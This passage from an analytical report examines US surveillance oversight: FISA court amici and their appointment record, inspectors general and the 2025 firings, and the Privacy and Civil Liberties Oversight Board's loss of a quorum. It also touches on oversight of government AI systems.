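One objection to adding outside lawyers was constitutional. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to concrete disputes, and a person who wants to appeal normally needs "standing", a personal stake such as an injury. The Congressional Research Service warned in March 2014 that an advocate with no such stake might not be able to appeal. Law professors Marty Lederman and Steve Vladeck had taken the opposite view. The limit to concrete disputes also raises serious doubts about the court's existing practice of approving entire surveillance programs.

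John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, objected in letters to Congress that the government would be less forthcoming if everything it told the judge also went to an independent adversary. He argued that the heightened duty of candor applies to ex parte hearings. His worry is reasonable, but Congress could have addressed it by writing the same duty into the new law. Bates wrote as if he also spoke for the other FISA judges, and Alex Kozinski, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote to Congress to disapprove of this.

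The stronger bills lost momentum. In August 2014 Bates opposed a Senate version that would have required special advocates to argue for privacy, and preferred a milder House version. Congress largely adopted the House approach in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

### What the 2015 law allows

Members of the amicus pool must have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field, so a candidate can qualify without any background in privacy. EPIC counted twelve members in 2023.

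There are two ways to appoint an amicus:

- The court "shall" appoint someone from the pool when an application presents, in the court's opinion, "a novel or significant interpretation of the law". It can decline by finding that an appointment is "not appropriate", and need not explain why.
- The court may appoint any person or organization in any case, including for technical expertise. A judge reviewing a surveillance request that relied on an AI tool could use this power to bring in an engineer.

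The judge also decides what the amicus works on. When the court appointed two amici in an April 2018 order, it limited them to issues it had specified. An amicus can read the papers in the case but has no power to search an agency's files for facts the government left out. If an FBI agent omits something from an application, usually neither the judge nor the amicus will know.

The law also doesn't require an amicus to oppose the government. It lists arguments for privacy and civil liberties first among an amicus's duties, but an amicus may instead explain a technology or address any other relevant area.

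Amici cannot appeal on their own because they are not parties to the case. In 2002, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of defense lawyers filed amicus briefs in the FISA appeals court, which ruled for the government. The government had no reason to appeal its own victory, so the amici asked the Supreme Court to let them join the case and challenge the ruling, but the Court refused.

The government, in contrast, can appeal any decision it loses, so an amicus who persuades the first judge may have to win again on appeal. If the amicus fails to persuade that judge, the decision is reviewed only if the court itself refers the question to the appeals court, as it did in a 2018 case about public access to its opinions.

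### How often the court appoints amici

From 1979 until the Snowden leaks, the FISA courts are known to have accepted only two amicus briefs, both in the 2002 case. They accepted amici seven more times before the 2015 law passed, mostly in disputes about access to the court's own records.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has published yearly counts since then. Since its report for 2017, it has also noted cases where the government dropped or changed a request after the court said it was considering appointing an amicus.

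| Year | Appointments | Requests dropped or changed after the court raised an amicus |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | about 5 | a "similarly small number" to 2017 |
| 2017 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 9 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 1 |
| 2021 | 7 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 |

The figure for 2015–16, about five appointments, is an estimate. It is the 17 appointments Patel and Koreh counted in roughly the first five years of the law, minus those the office reported for 2017 to 2019 and one from early 2020. In 2025 the court again had amici in its annual review of Section 702, according to ODNI (2025).

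These numbers overstate how many cases had an amicus, because the office counts each person separately at each stage. Eight of the nine appointments in 2018 came from two cases that went to both the FISA court and the appeals court. The group of amici is also small. The court first appointed Amy Jeffress in an August 2015 order, and she received further appointments in 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024.

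The last column shows that from 2017 through 2020, the government dropped or changed seven requests after learning that an amicus might join the case. The office recorded two as full denials, three as partial denials and two as modifications. Perhaps the government didn't want to defend those requests against an opponent. But a judge who raises the possibility of an amicus is also telling the government that the request has a legal problem, and this alone might have led the government to drop or change it. Either way, the court didn't answer the new legal question, and the government could raise it later in a different form.

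The office reported only one formal refusal to appoint an amicus between 2017 and 2024, in 2022. However, a judge who doesn't consider a question novel or significant never has to issue a formal refusal, so this number doesn't measure how many important cases went ahead without an amicus.

### What judges did with the arguments

Patel and Koreh studied the first five years of the 2015 law from the point of view of people who wanted to reform the court. They asked whether the court had appointed amici in all the critical cases, and whether judges then became less likely to endorse the government's position. They worked only from what the government had released. Between the law's passage and their study, 45 decisions became public. Amici were known to have filed briefs in 13 cases, but the briefs were public in only six.

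In three cases, an outside lawyer, or amicus, seemed to be missing. In June 2015, the government asked to continue collecting phone records in bulk, although the legal authority had expired a day or two before Congress passed its replacement. Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that the question was novel or significant, but found an amicus "not appropriate" because the answer was obvious. Critics replied that Congress had already decided that such cases need an amicus, and that Saylor had confused "not appropriate" with "not necessary". The critics' reading is better, and a judge who has heard only one side is also poorly placed to know whether the other side has a reasonable argument.

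In December 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan ruled on the first request under the new limits on collecting phone records. Civil liberties groups had publicly warned that the government could interpret a key term in those limits too broadly, but the published opinion contains no sign that Hogan considered appointing an amicus. The third case was the 2016–17 review of Section 702.

Some of the early reluctance to appoint amici was practical. In another case from June 2015, the court declined partly because it had not yet named its pool, according to ODNI's *Release of Three Opinions Issued by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. But John Cline, a defense lawyer in the pool, resigned in December 2017 after two years without a case. He told the presiding judges that the courts were not using amici as much as Congress had intended.

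Patel and Koreh found that judges had mostly rejected the amici's legal arguments, which often relied on decisions by ordinary federal courts. Judges forced the government to change its practices only when overwhelming evidence showed that an agency had broken the rules, and most of the changes were fairly modest procedural requirements. They still saw some value in the system, because judges had to engage with arguments about civil liberties, and Congress, reporters and the public could examine the reasoning in the opinions that were published.

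This is useful evidence that amici did not transform the court, but weaker evidence that they had little effect, because a judge can reject an amicus's main argument and still write a narrower ruling in response to it. Researchers would need to read the briefs to see whether that happened, and more than half of them were secret.

### The travel-vetting case

The clearest recent example of amici influencing a program began with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. That law let agencies search Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to come to the United States, even if they aren't suspected of anything. The messages these searches find may be to or from Americans, so if the NSA reports the results, it could give border officials the name of an American relative, friend or business contact.

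The law gave the government 90 days to submit its existing Section 702 rules to the court for approval. The government filed them on July 19, 2024. Four days later, the court decided that the filing raised novel or significant questions and appointed amici (ODNI, 2025). The court asked them to address two questions.

The first concerned a new ban on FBI searches that seek only evidence of a crime, with no foreign intelligence purpose. The court ruled that the statute itself applied the ban only to data from approvals that the government requested in 2024 or later. This made no immediate difference, because the FBI's revised rules already applied the ban to all of the data. It could matter later, because an agency can ask the court to approve different rules for the older data, but only Congress can change a statute.

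The second question was whether the NSA's rules for vetting travelers protected Americans' information well enough to satisfy FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Both the amici and the government filed briefs. In September the court ruled that the NSA's revised rules were lawful and said it was satisfied with how the NSA had dealt with certain past compliance incidents in its vetting.

On paper, this was a win for the government. ODNI's summary of the ruling mentions no new limits on naming Americans. But such limits do exist, and a post on a legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, credits an amicus with them. Drawing on a 2026 staff report from the PCLOB, the post describes a two-part test. The NSA generally shares information about an American in response to a vetting request only if both of these conditions hold:

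- The information is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking.
- The NSA reasonably believes that it contains "significant foreign intelligence information".

According to the post, these limits came after an amicus drew the court's attention to the risk of exposing Americans' identities. The post does not give a date or name the ruling. The limits probably come from the September 2024 case, because the court had asked amici about these rules.

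The post and the official summary are compatible if the NSA tightened its rules during the case and the court then approved the tighter version. The judge could also have made the limits a condition of approval. Or the limits may already have been in the July draft, and the amici helped persuade the court to keep them, which would be a smaller achievement. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

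Still, the credit is fairly believable, because the post comes from a supporter of Section 702 who thinks the limits may go too far and has no obvious reason to flatter the amici. The case also shows that counting wins and losses can mislead. The government won on the second question, but an American whose name appears in a foreign traveler's messages probably has more protection because an amicus took part.

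### The 2024 rules and the dispute over them

The same 2024 law requires the court to appoint at least one amicus whenever it reviews the government's Section 702 certifications or the rules that go with them. These certifications are the yearly documents in which officials describe the kinds of intelligence they want to collect. The requirement no longer depends on whether the judge considers the legal questions new. The court can still decline if it finds that an amicus is "not appropriate" or would probably cause "undue delay".

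The new rule closed a gap. In 2023, the court ruled on three Section 702 certifications and modified the orders in all three, but appointed no amicus all year. In 2024, the rule's first year, the court never used either ground for declining to appoint one. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, however, so the rule will have no new annual reviews to cover unless Congress restores the program.

However, Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that other parts of the law had limited the issues amici may address and tilted their selection toward former government personnel. Goitein, who directs national security work at the Brennan Center, argued that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases and urged Congress to strengthen the role of amici.

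Both changes partly wrote existing practice into law. Judges were already choosing the questions in 2018, and Patel and Koreh found in 2021 that the pool of outside lawyers leaned heavily toward former national security officials and prosecutors. They accepted that these lawyers could argue for civil liberties, but thought the lawyers' dominance in the pool made the court look resistant to those arguments.

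There is a good case for appointing former insiders as amici, because they know how agencies collect and search data. A lawyer without that background may miss a problem buried in a technical procedure. But former insiders may also share the agencies' assumptions about what is normal. A pool of amici with mixed backgrounds would help, and in the most important cases the court could appoint two with different backgrounds.

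The limit on issues seems more harmful. A lawyer who can only answer the judge's questions has little chance to raise an issue the judge missed. The judge did ask the right question about vetting, but nobody can count on that in every case.

Even if amici could freely choose which issues to address, they could not discover facts missing from the government's filings. Goitein told the committee that the FBI had failed to follow the required procedures for one of its methods of searching Section 702 data, and that the government had neither tracked nor audited those searches. As a result, nobody knows how many searches for Americans' information agents made that way, or how many broke the rules. An amicus working from court papers would have had no obvious way to find these searches.

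The Volokh Conspiracy post raises the opposite concern, that amici may persuade the court to protect privacy too strictly. In its hypothetical example, intelligence files link someone seeking to enter the United States to an American drug smuggler. If the American's name does not count as significant foreign intelligence, the NSA might have to withhold it from border officials who could use it. The post suggests that the limits may be "overkill" for vetting, but says outsiders may lack the facts to debate the question.

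The concern is legitimate, but the example doesn't support it well, because a name that helps stop drug smuggling from abroad would often seem to meet both parts of the test. The agencies could help by counting how often the limits have kept a name from border officials and how often that name later proved important. The government can also ask the court to loosen the limits, or appeal if the court refuses, while amici who think the limits are too weak have no equivalent right.

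### How far the effect can be measured

Comparing cases with amici to cases without them does not measure their effect well, because the judges choose which cases get an amicus. They are supposed to choose the ones with new and difficult legal questions, where the government is more likely to lose even if nobody argues against it. The comparison could therefore make amici look more effective than they are. It could also make them look less effective, since a judge who already plans to approve a controversial program may appoint an amicus to make the ruling look more solid.

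The government also affects which cases are available to study. It withdrew or changed seven requests before an amicus could argue against them, and these may have been among its weakest. The executive branch then decides which opinions and briefs the public can read.

Comparing the years before and after the 2024 rule would not help much either. The court had already modified every Section 702 application since 2015, including those it reviewed without an amicus, so the modification rate cannot rise. Large changes have also happened without amici. In April 2017 the NSA stopped part of its "upstream" collection, which scans messages as they cross the internet's main cables, because it could not follow the privacy rules. That change came out of the 2016–17 review, which Patel and Koreh had listed among the cases that lacked an amicus.

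Individual cases are better evidence when they show how an argument led to a result. The vetting limits address the specific risk that an amicus reportedly raised, which makes coincidence less likely. The court's January 2025 refusal to let the FBI use a classified technique is harder to interpret. An amicus took part, but the judge might have read the statute the same way without one.

The court could produce much stronger evidence with little extra work. A judge could write down a provisional decision before reading the amicus's brief, then record any changes to it after reading the brief. The court could publish yearly totals from these records without revealing any secrets. In some of the cases where a judge is unsure whether the law calls for an amicus, the court could also decide at random whether to appoint one, then compare the outcomes. With so few cases a year, this comparison would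 take a long time to detect anything but a large effect.

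## How independent are inspectors general?

FISA court judges and the amici who advise them work from the papers the government files. An inspector general can search the agency's own records for what the government left out. Of the existing overseers, inspectors general are therefore the most likely to catch a false or incomplete account of a secret program.

Inspectors general depend on the officials they may have to criticize. The president can fire them, and the heads of some departments can stop their inquiries on national security grounds. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them in one day. A judge later ruled that the firings broke the law but let them stand.

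### Records, subpoenas and reports to Congress

Before 1978, auditors at many agencies worked for the managers they audited. A Senate committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest", and the Inspector General Act of that year moved audits and investigations in 12 agencies to separate officials who ran no programs. Wilhelm (2023) counts 70 of these offices in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, a Congressional Research Service primer updated in August 2026.

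Inspectors general hire their own staff and choose most of what they investigate. Most can demand documents from outsiders but not testimony, so an engineer at a company that built an AI system could decline to answer their questions. The Pentagon's inspector general is one of the few who can also compel testimony.

Twice a year, each office writes a report for Congress and sends it first to the agency head. *Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) explains that the head may not edit the report and has 30 days to pass it on, then another 60 to make it public. An inspector general who finds something especially serious can send the agency head a "seven-day letter", which the head must forward to Congress within a week. The office cannot force an agency to accept its recommendations, but reporting to both the agency and Congress gives it some leverage, because Congress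 will usually know when an agency has rejected one.

### When a department head can halt an inquiry

The law treats some secret subjects differently. At the Pentagon, the inspector general comes under the "authority, direction, and control" of the secretary of defense for any inquiry that needs information about these matters, as listed in LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*:

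- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence
- other Pentagon units' ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary can stop the inspector general from starting or finishing such an inquiry, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena. The inspector general must then report the decision to Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to send the reasons. The secretaries of the treasury and homeland security have similar powers. The director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA do too, but they must give their reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days.

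Almost any serious inquiry into military AI would fall under this clause. Examining Maven's files, for example, would almost certainly involve the first two items on the list.

There is a reasonable case for the clause, since an inquiry during an operation could expose an agent or a plan. The duty to tell Congress also deters secretaries from halting embarrassing inquiries, because doing so draws attention to them. But the duty applies only when a secretary formally uses the power. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a March 2026 essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, recounts a New York Times report about the Pentagon's current inspector general, Platte Moring. His staff had proposed to evaluate military targeting in strikes on boats suspected of carrying cocaine. Moring froze the proposal because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that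 the review "could become highly political". By that account, the secretary never had to forbid the review, so the clause did not entitle Congress to an explanation.

### Three reviews of FBI surveillance

The Justice Department's inspector general has produced the best public evidence of what an inspector general can achieve inside a secret program. Three of the office's reviews used quite different methods.

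| Review | What it covered | How it checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter Page, December 2019 | 4 FISA applications on one person | Compared the applications with everything the FBI knew | 17 significant errors and omissions |
| Accuracy audit, March 2020 and September 2021 | 29 FISA applications from 8 field offices | Compared each factual statement with the FBI's supporting file | 4 files missing at first; about 20 problems per application in the other 25 |
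| FBI queries, October 2025 | One year of searches of Section 702 data, including about 9,089 for Americans | Relied on Justice Department lawyers' rulings on each search | 127 of the 9,089 broke the rules |

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, who had advised Trump's 2016 campaign on foreign policy and whom the FBI suspected of ties to Russian intelligence. The FISA court had approved the surveillance in October 2016 and renewed it three times. The inspector general's staff read more than a million records and interviewed more than 100 people. They found that the FBI's applications to the court had left out facts that weakened its case, including that Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email on this point and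 later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four orders had lacked a sufficient basis.

The department's lawyers and a FISA judge had approved each of these applications. The inspector general found the errors, but only about three years after the first order and with a very large effort on a single case.

Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI’s surveillance applications* reports that the "fundamental and serious errors" found in the earlier review of the Page case led to a wider audit. The audit tested the Woods Procedures, which require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. The auditors selected 29 applications concerning Americans from the five years ending in September 2019.

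The FBI could not find the file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported facts in each of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application, with about 65 in the worst. The Justice Department and the FBI then did their own review of the applications and reported roughly 200 errors to the FISA court, but considered only a handful of them material. In the final report, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures. The FBI also found that, of the files for more than 7,000 applications since 2015, over 180 were missing or incomplete.

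Defenders of the FBI could point out that most of the errors were small, such as a wrong date, and that few would have changed a judge's mind. But this audit could not detect most omissions, which were the worst problems in the Page case. Comparing an application with its supporting file shows whether the statements in it have support, but not what else the FBI knew. The auditors also chose the sample by judgment instead of at random, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate for all FISA applications.

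A query is a search of communications that the government has already collected. FBI staff may query Section 702 data for an American's name or email address only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence. For years they often broke this rule. Justice Department reviews found that "batch jobs", in which one action runs many searches at once, produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 through 2021.

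When Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, it also ordered the inspector general to check whether they worked. The resulting report, DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), covers the first year after the change. Of about 9,089 searches for Americans, 127 broke the rules, which makes a compliance rate of 98.6%. In 68 of these, the search itself failed the legal standard:

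- 37 because of a typing error in the search term
- 13 because the user searched more broadly than the approval or the facts allowed, mostly by leaving off a planned filter
- 18 because the FBI did not have enough facts to justify the search

Most of the other violations were searches without a lawyer's prior approval, and nearly half of those occurred in the first two months after that approval became mandatory. The reviewers concluded that the widespread abuse of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but that one year was too short to show the problem was over.

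This is encouraging, but the inspector general did not check any individual searches. The staff interviewed 26 people, read internal documents and court filings, and relied on lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division to judge each search. That was sensible, since those lawyers are the specialists and had reported most of the earlier abuses to the court. Still, 98.6% is the executive branch's own figure, which the inspector general reviewed and reported. It also leaves out searches that the FBI's system never logged, including an unknown number made with a filter tool that nobody had treated as a way of running queries.

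The inspector general had last reviewed the FBI's use of Section 702 under an order from Congress in 2012. The abuses grew after that, and the National Security Division's regular checks began finding them around 2016. A permanent audit by people close to the program was better at detecting the trend than a large review every decade or so. An inspector general is probably more useful for testing whether such an audit can be trusted, and a sample of a few hundred searches would have been enough to test that here.

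Two episodes show how much the review depended on voluntary cooperation. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined to be interviewed about approving searches for politicians and journalists. DOJ OIG decided not to try to compel him, mainly because he had held the job for only about a month of the period under review. It also found that the FBI recorded the sensitive requests its deputy director approved but not the ones he refused, which made it impossible to tell how strict the approval process was. DOJ OIG recommended recording both. The FBI objected that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. DOJ OIG replied that a spreadsheet would be enough, but it had no power to make the FBI adopt the recommendation.

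Strict oversight may also have deterred legitimate searches. FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in one year to 5,518 in the next. Several officials worried that staff were skipping searches they ought to run, and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied the cause of the drop. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

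### The complaint that did not reach Congress

An intelligence officer who sees a secret program go wrong cannot lawfully take the details to a reporter. The law offers a route to Congress for an "urgent concern". The term includes a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in how an intelligence activity is funded, administered or operated. It excludes mere disagreements about policy. The route has these steps:

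1. The employee or contractor takes the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, according to ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the employee may go to the committees directly, after telling the agency head and following instructions on how to protect the secrets involved.

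In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26. Maguire consulted the Justice Department and did not forward the complaint.

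The Department of Justice's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, dated September 24, 2019, argued that the director did not have to send the complaint to Congress as an urgent concern, because the call had nothing to do with an intelligence activity under the director's authority. This reading of the definition is plausible, since a president's conversation with a foreign leader is diplomacy. The larger problem was that the executive branch could overrule the inspector general about a complaint against the president.

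The complaint came out because Atkinson reported to Congress as well as to the executive branch. In early September he told the intelligence committees that it existed, though not what was in it, and the resulting pressure forced its release later that month. The House impeached Trump in December, and Trump removed Atkinson the following spring.

Congress later closed this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence authorization act for 2022 gave inspectors general in the intelligence agencies sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. This would help an analyst who believed that a watchlisting model was flagging the wrong people, because the agency could no longer dismiss the complaint as a policy disagreement. But whether a complaint qualifies as urgent now depends on who the inspector general is.

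### The firings of January 2025

After Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress tried to make them harder to remove. A 2022 law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal, with detailed reasons specific to the case. The law still allowed a president to fire an inspector general for almost any reason.

On January 24, 2025, the White House fired 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons. The dismissals removed 11 of the 13 inspectors general then serving in Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon's. CBPP (2025), a budget research group, puts the total slightly lower, at 15 of the 25 serving inspectors general whom the Senate had confirmed. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen,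 reports that Trump had fired at least four more by March 2026.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The government argued that a president may remove an inspector general without giving cause or 30 days' notice to Congress. Judge Ana Reyes rejected that argument in September 2025. "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," Reyes wrote, according to The Washington Times. But Reyes refused to reinstate the eight. Reinstatement requires harm that money cannot repair, and Reyes held that losing 30 days in the job did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Trump could also have notified Congress and fired them again 30 days later.

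The judge's reasoning is hard to fault on what the eight inspectors general had lost. But the notice requirement exists largely to give Congress a month to ask why an inspector general is leaving and what investigations are under way. Congress lost that month, and the judge did not have to weigh that loss. A president can therefore break the notice rule and, at least in this case, still have the removals stand.

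There is no public sign that a higher court has changed the outcome. That became less likely when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may freely fire members of independent agencies.

### Who runs the offices now

By late March 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's replacement inspectors general, including those for the Pentagon, the CIA and the intelligence community as a whole, three of the offices most likely to encounter classified AI. According to for250more's *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025*, Moring was one of five inspector general nominees the Senate confirmed on December 18, 2025, in a single 53–43 vote on 97 nominees.

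Many of the replacements have political ties. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from a watchdog group that opposed the firings, says that most of those confirmed had worked in Trump's administration. The group raises particular doubts about the independence or qualifications of four nominees, including Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community. Fox now has sole authority to decide whether a complaint like the one from 2019 is an urgent concern. Broadwater reported in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (August 2026) that some of the new inspectors general were pursuing alleged fraud in the states instead of examining their own agencies. But Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (May 2026) found that at least two of the three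 latest nominees had worked in an inspector general's office.

Vacancies have fallen from their peak but were still common in 2026. In October 2025, 28 of the posts that need Senate confirmation were empty, more than three quarters of them, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*. CREW put the share at just over 55% early in 2026. In September the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the administration had kept temporary leaders in the Commerce and Education posts longer than the law allows. In the first week of December, Senate committees were considering nominees for six posts: Interior, Education, NASA, the General Services Administration, State, and Housing and Urban Development. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through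 the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) links the hurry to Democrats taking control of the Senate in January.

Leaving an inspector general's post vacant is not always worse than filling it. Under the 2022 law, the deputy normally takes over, and a president who prefers someone else must choose a senior official who already works for an inspector general. Executive Functions finds that the administration has mostly complied, so career staff run many of the offices, and argues that this arrangement is better than appointing loyalists.

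Events at the Pentagon partly support that view. While the post was vacant, an acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app to discuss military strikes. The confirmed successor froze the proposed review of boat strikes. But the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the Signal report, and there was no such request for the boat strikes review. Pressure from Congress may explain the difference at least as well as who held the post.

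A partisan background does not always keep an inspector general from acting independently. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump appointed as the Labor Department's inspector general, aggressively investigated Trump's labor secretary, and two of the secretary's senior aides resigned.

Inspector general offices are also shrinking. The Partnership for Public Service found that the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, these offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. These counts don't measure the quality of the reports. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, which suggests that the cuts are a large part of the reason for the decline.

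### What they have done about AI

In a report to Congress released in May 2019, a few months before the Ukraine complaint, Atkinson noted that the government planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, with "little indication" that oversight of it was a high priority. Atkinson warned that if spending on oversight stayed so far behind spending on AI, the result could be an "accountability deficit". Strout, who covered the report for the defense news site C4ISRNET, wrote that Atkinson's office had made AI oversight one of its five main objectives and had brought in experts to brief the other intelligence inspectors general.

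Some audits have followed. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general published one on how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work. It described adoption as being at an early stage and held back by problems such as difficulty hiring technical staff and modernizing old data systems. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had taken steps to govern its use of AI but needed to do more to ensure that use was appropriate.

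Both audits mainly checked whether an agency had a policy, a list of its systems and people to run them. Auditors are used to reviewing management in this way, and it is useful because nobody can test a system that is missing from the list. But it does not measure how often a targeting or watchlisting model is wrong. The query review relied on specialists' rulings even about whether a search for a name was legal, which is a matter of applying a written rule to facts. Reviewers would have much more reason to defer to the agency about a neural network.

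Inspectors general of defense and intelligence agencies may have examined AI further in classified reports. But Atkinson's warning was about the gap between what agencies spend on AI and what they spend on checking it. The use of AI in war and intelligence has grown greatly since 2019, while inspectors general in the Cabinet departments have been losing staff.

### Should inspectors general answer to the president?

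The constitutional argument for presidential control is that Article II gives the executive power to the president alone. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch and investigate on its behalf, so the president must be able to direct and remove them. Otherwise an unelected official could use subpoenas and public reports to damage an administration that voters chose. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner made a more practical argument, complaining that inspectors general formed a "circle of unaccountability" and calling the January firings a first step in restoring integrity. T. March Bell, whom Trump appointed at the Department of Health and Human Services, has described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the head of the department.

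The practical complaint is partly true. In Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs*, a former inspector general recalls that most colleagues did exemplary work but a few lacked the skill or courage for the job, and proposes a clearer process for removing them.

The law already let the president remove a bad inspector general after giving a month's notice and a reason. It also gave inspectors general no power to stop a program or change a policy, so they take little executive power away from anyone. They can find out what happened and tell Congress. An inspector general who works to advance the president's initiatives is not much use for that, because Congress cannot tell whether a favorable report means the program is sound.

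The democratic argument is also weakest where programs are secret. Voters cannot punish a president for a classified system that misidentifies people unless someone with access reports the failure and the report reaches the public. If the president who runs the system can fire that person at will, the voters' control depends on the president's willingness to have failures exposed.

Joseph Cuffari's career as inspector general of homeland security offers evidence both for and against the independence of inspectors general. In 2024 a panel of fellow inspectors general found misconduct by Cuffari and recommended that President Biden consider removing him. Biden could have removed him by sending Congress the panel's findings and waiting 30 days, but did not. In March 2026 Cuffari told Congress that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office's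 work, although the department's top lawyer had urged him not to discuss the matter with Congress. Soon afterward, President Trump fired Noem over an advertising campaign that Cuffari had been investigating.

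## What does an oversight board lose when it has no quorum?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) sits outside the agencies it reviews, so no department head can halt its work the way some can halt an inspector general's. But it needs at least three members in office to open an investigation or issue findings as a board, and it has had only one since January 2025.

The board's staff have kept working and published at least four reports between then and late 2026, but they can only finish projects that an earlier board approved. With one member left, there is also nobody to write a dissent.

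### From White House office to independent agency

Congress created the board in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, and placed it inside the White House. Members served "at the pleasure of the President". The White House made more than 200 changes to the draft of their first annual report to Congress and cut a passage on antiterrorism programs that might intrude on civil liberties. In 2007, Lanny Davis, a Democratic member, resigned over the edits. A district court recounted this history in an opinion attached to the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

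In August 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. Every member now needed Senate confirmation and served a six-year term. Congress deleted the words saying that members served at the president's pleasure, but did not say whether a president could still remove them. It also did not let the board issue subpoenas itself. A majority of the members can ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the executive branch, and the attorney general can refuse in writing.

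The 2007 law ended the old members' terms in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no replacements until August 2012. The table uses the dates on PCLOB's *Board Members* page.

| Period | Members in office | Months without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 – January 2008 | White House board | – |
| January 2008 – August 2012 | None | 54 |
| August 2012 – January 2017 | Four or five | – |
| January 2017 – October 2018 | Two, then one | 21 |
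| October 2018 – July 2021 | Three to five | – |
| July 2021 – February 2022 | Two | 7 |
| February 2022 – January 2025 | Four or five | – |
| January 2025 – December 2026 | One | 22 |

The board has lacked a quorum for about 50 of the 172 months since August 2012, or 29% of the time. Counting from January 2008, when the independent agency legally began, the share is 46%. These figures could be off by a month or two, because the board lists only the month in which some members left. They also treat the members removed in 2025 as gone, although the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled that May that two of them still held their seats. The government appealed, and the board said in September 2025 that it had no quorum.

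Presidents of both parties let the earlier gaps happen. The first began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. In 2017 President Trump said on Fox News that many unfilled government jobs were "unnecessary to have", according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). In 2021 civil liberties groups urged President Biden to fill the empty seats, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agency Overseeing Surveillance Post-9/11 Hampered by Empty Seats* (2021).

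### The removals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed the board's three Democrats and told them, without giving a reason, to resign by the end of January 23 or lose their positions. The White House did not ask Beth Williams, the only Republican, to resign, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The fifth seat was already empty because the Senate had not acted on a nomination that Biden made in June 2024.

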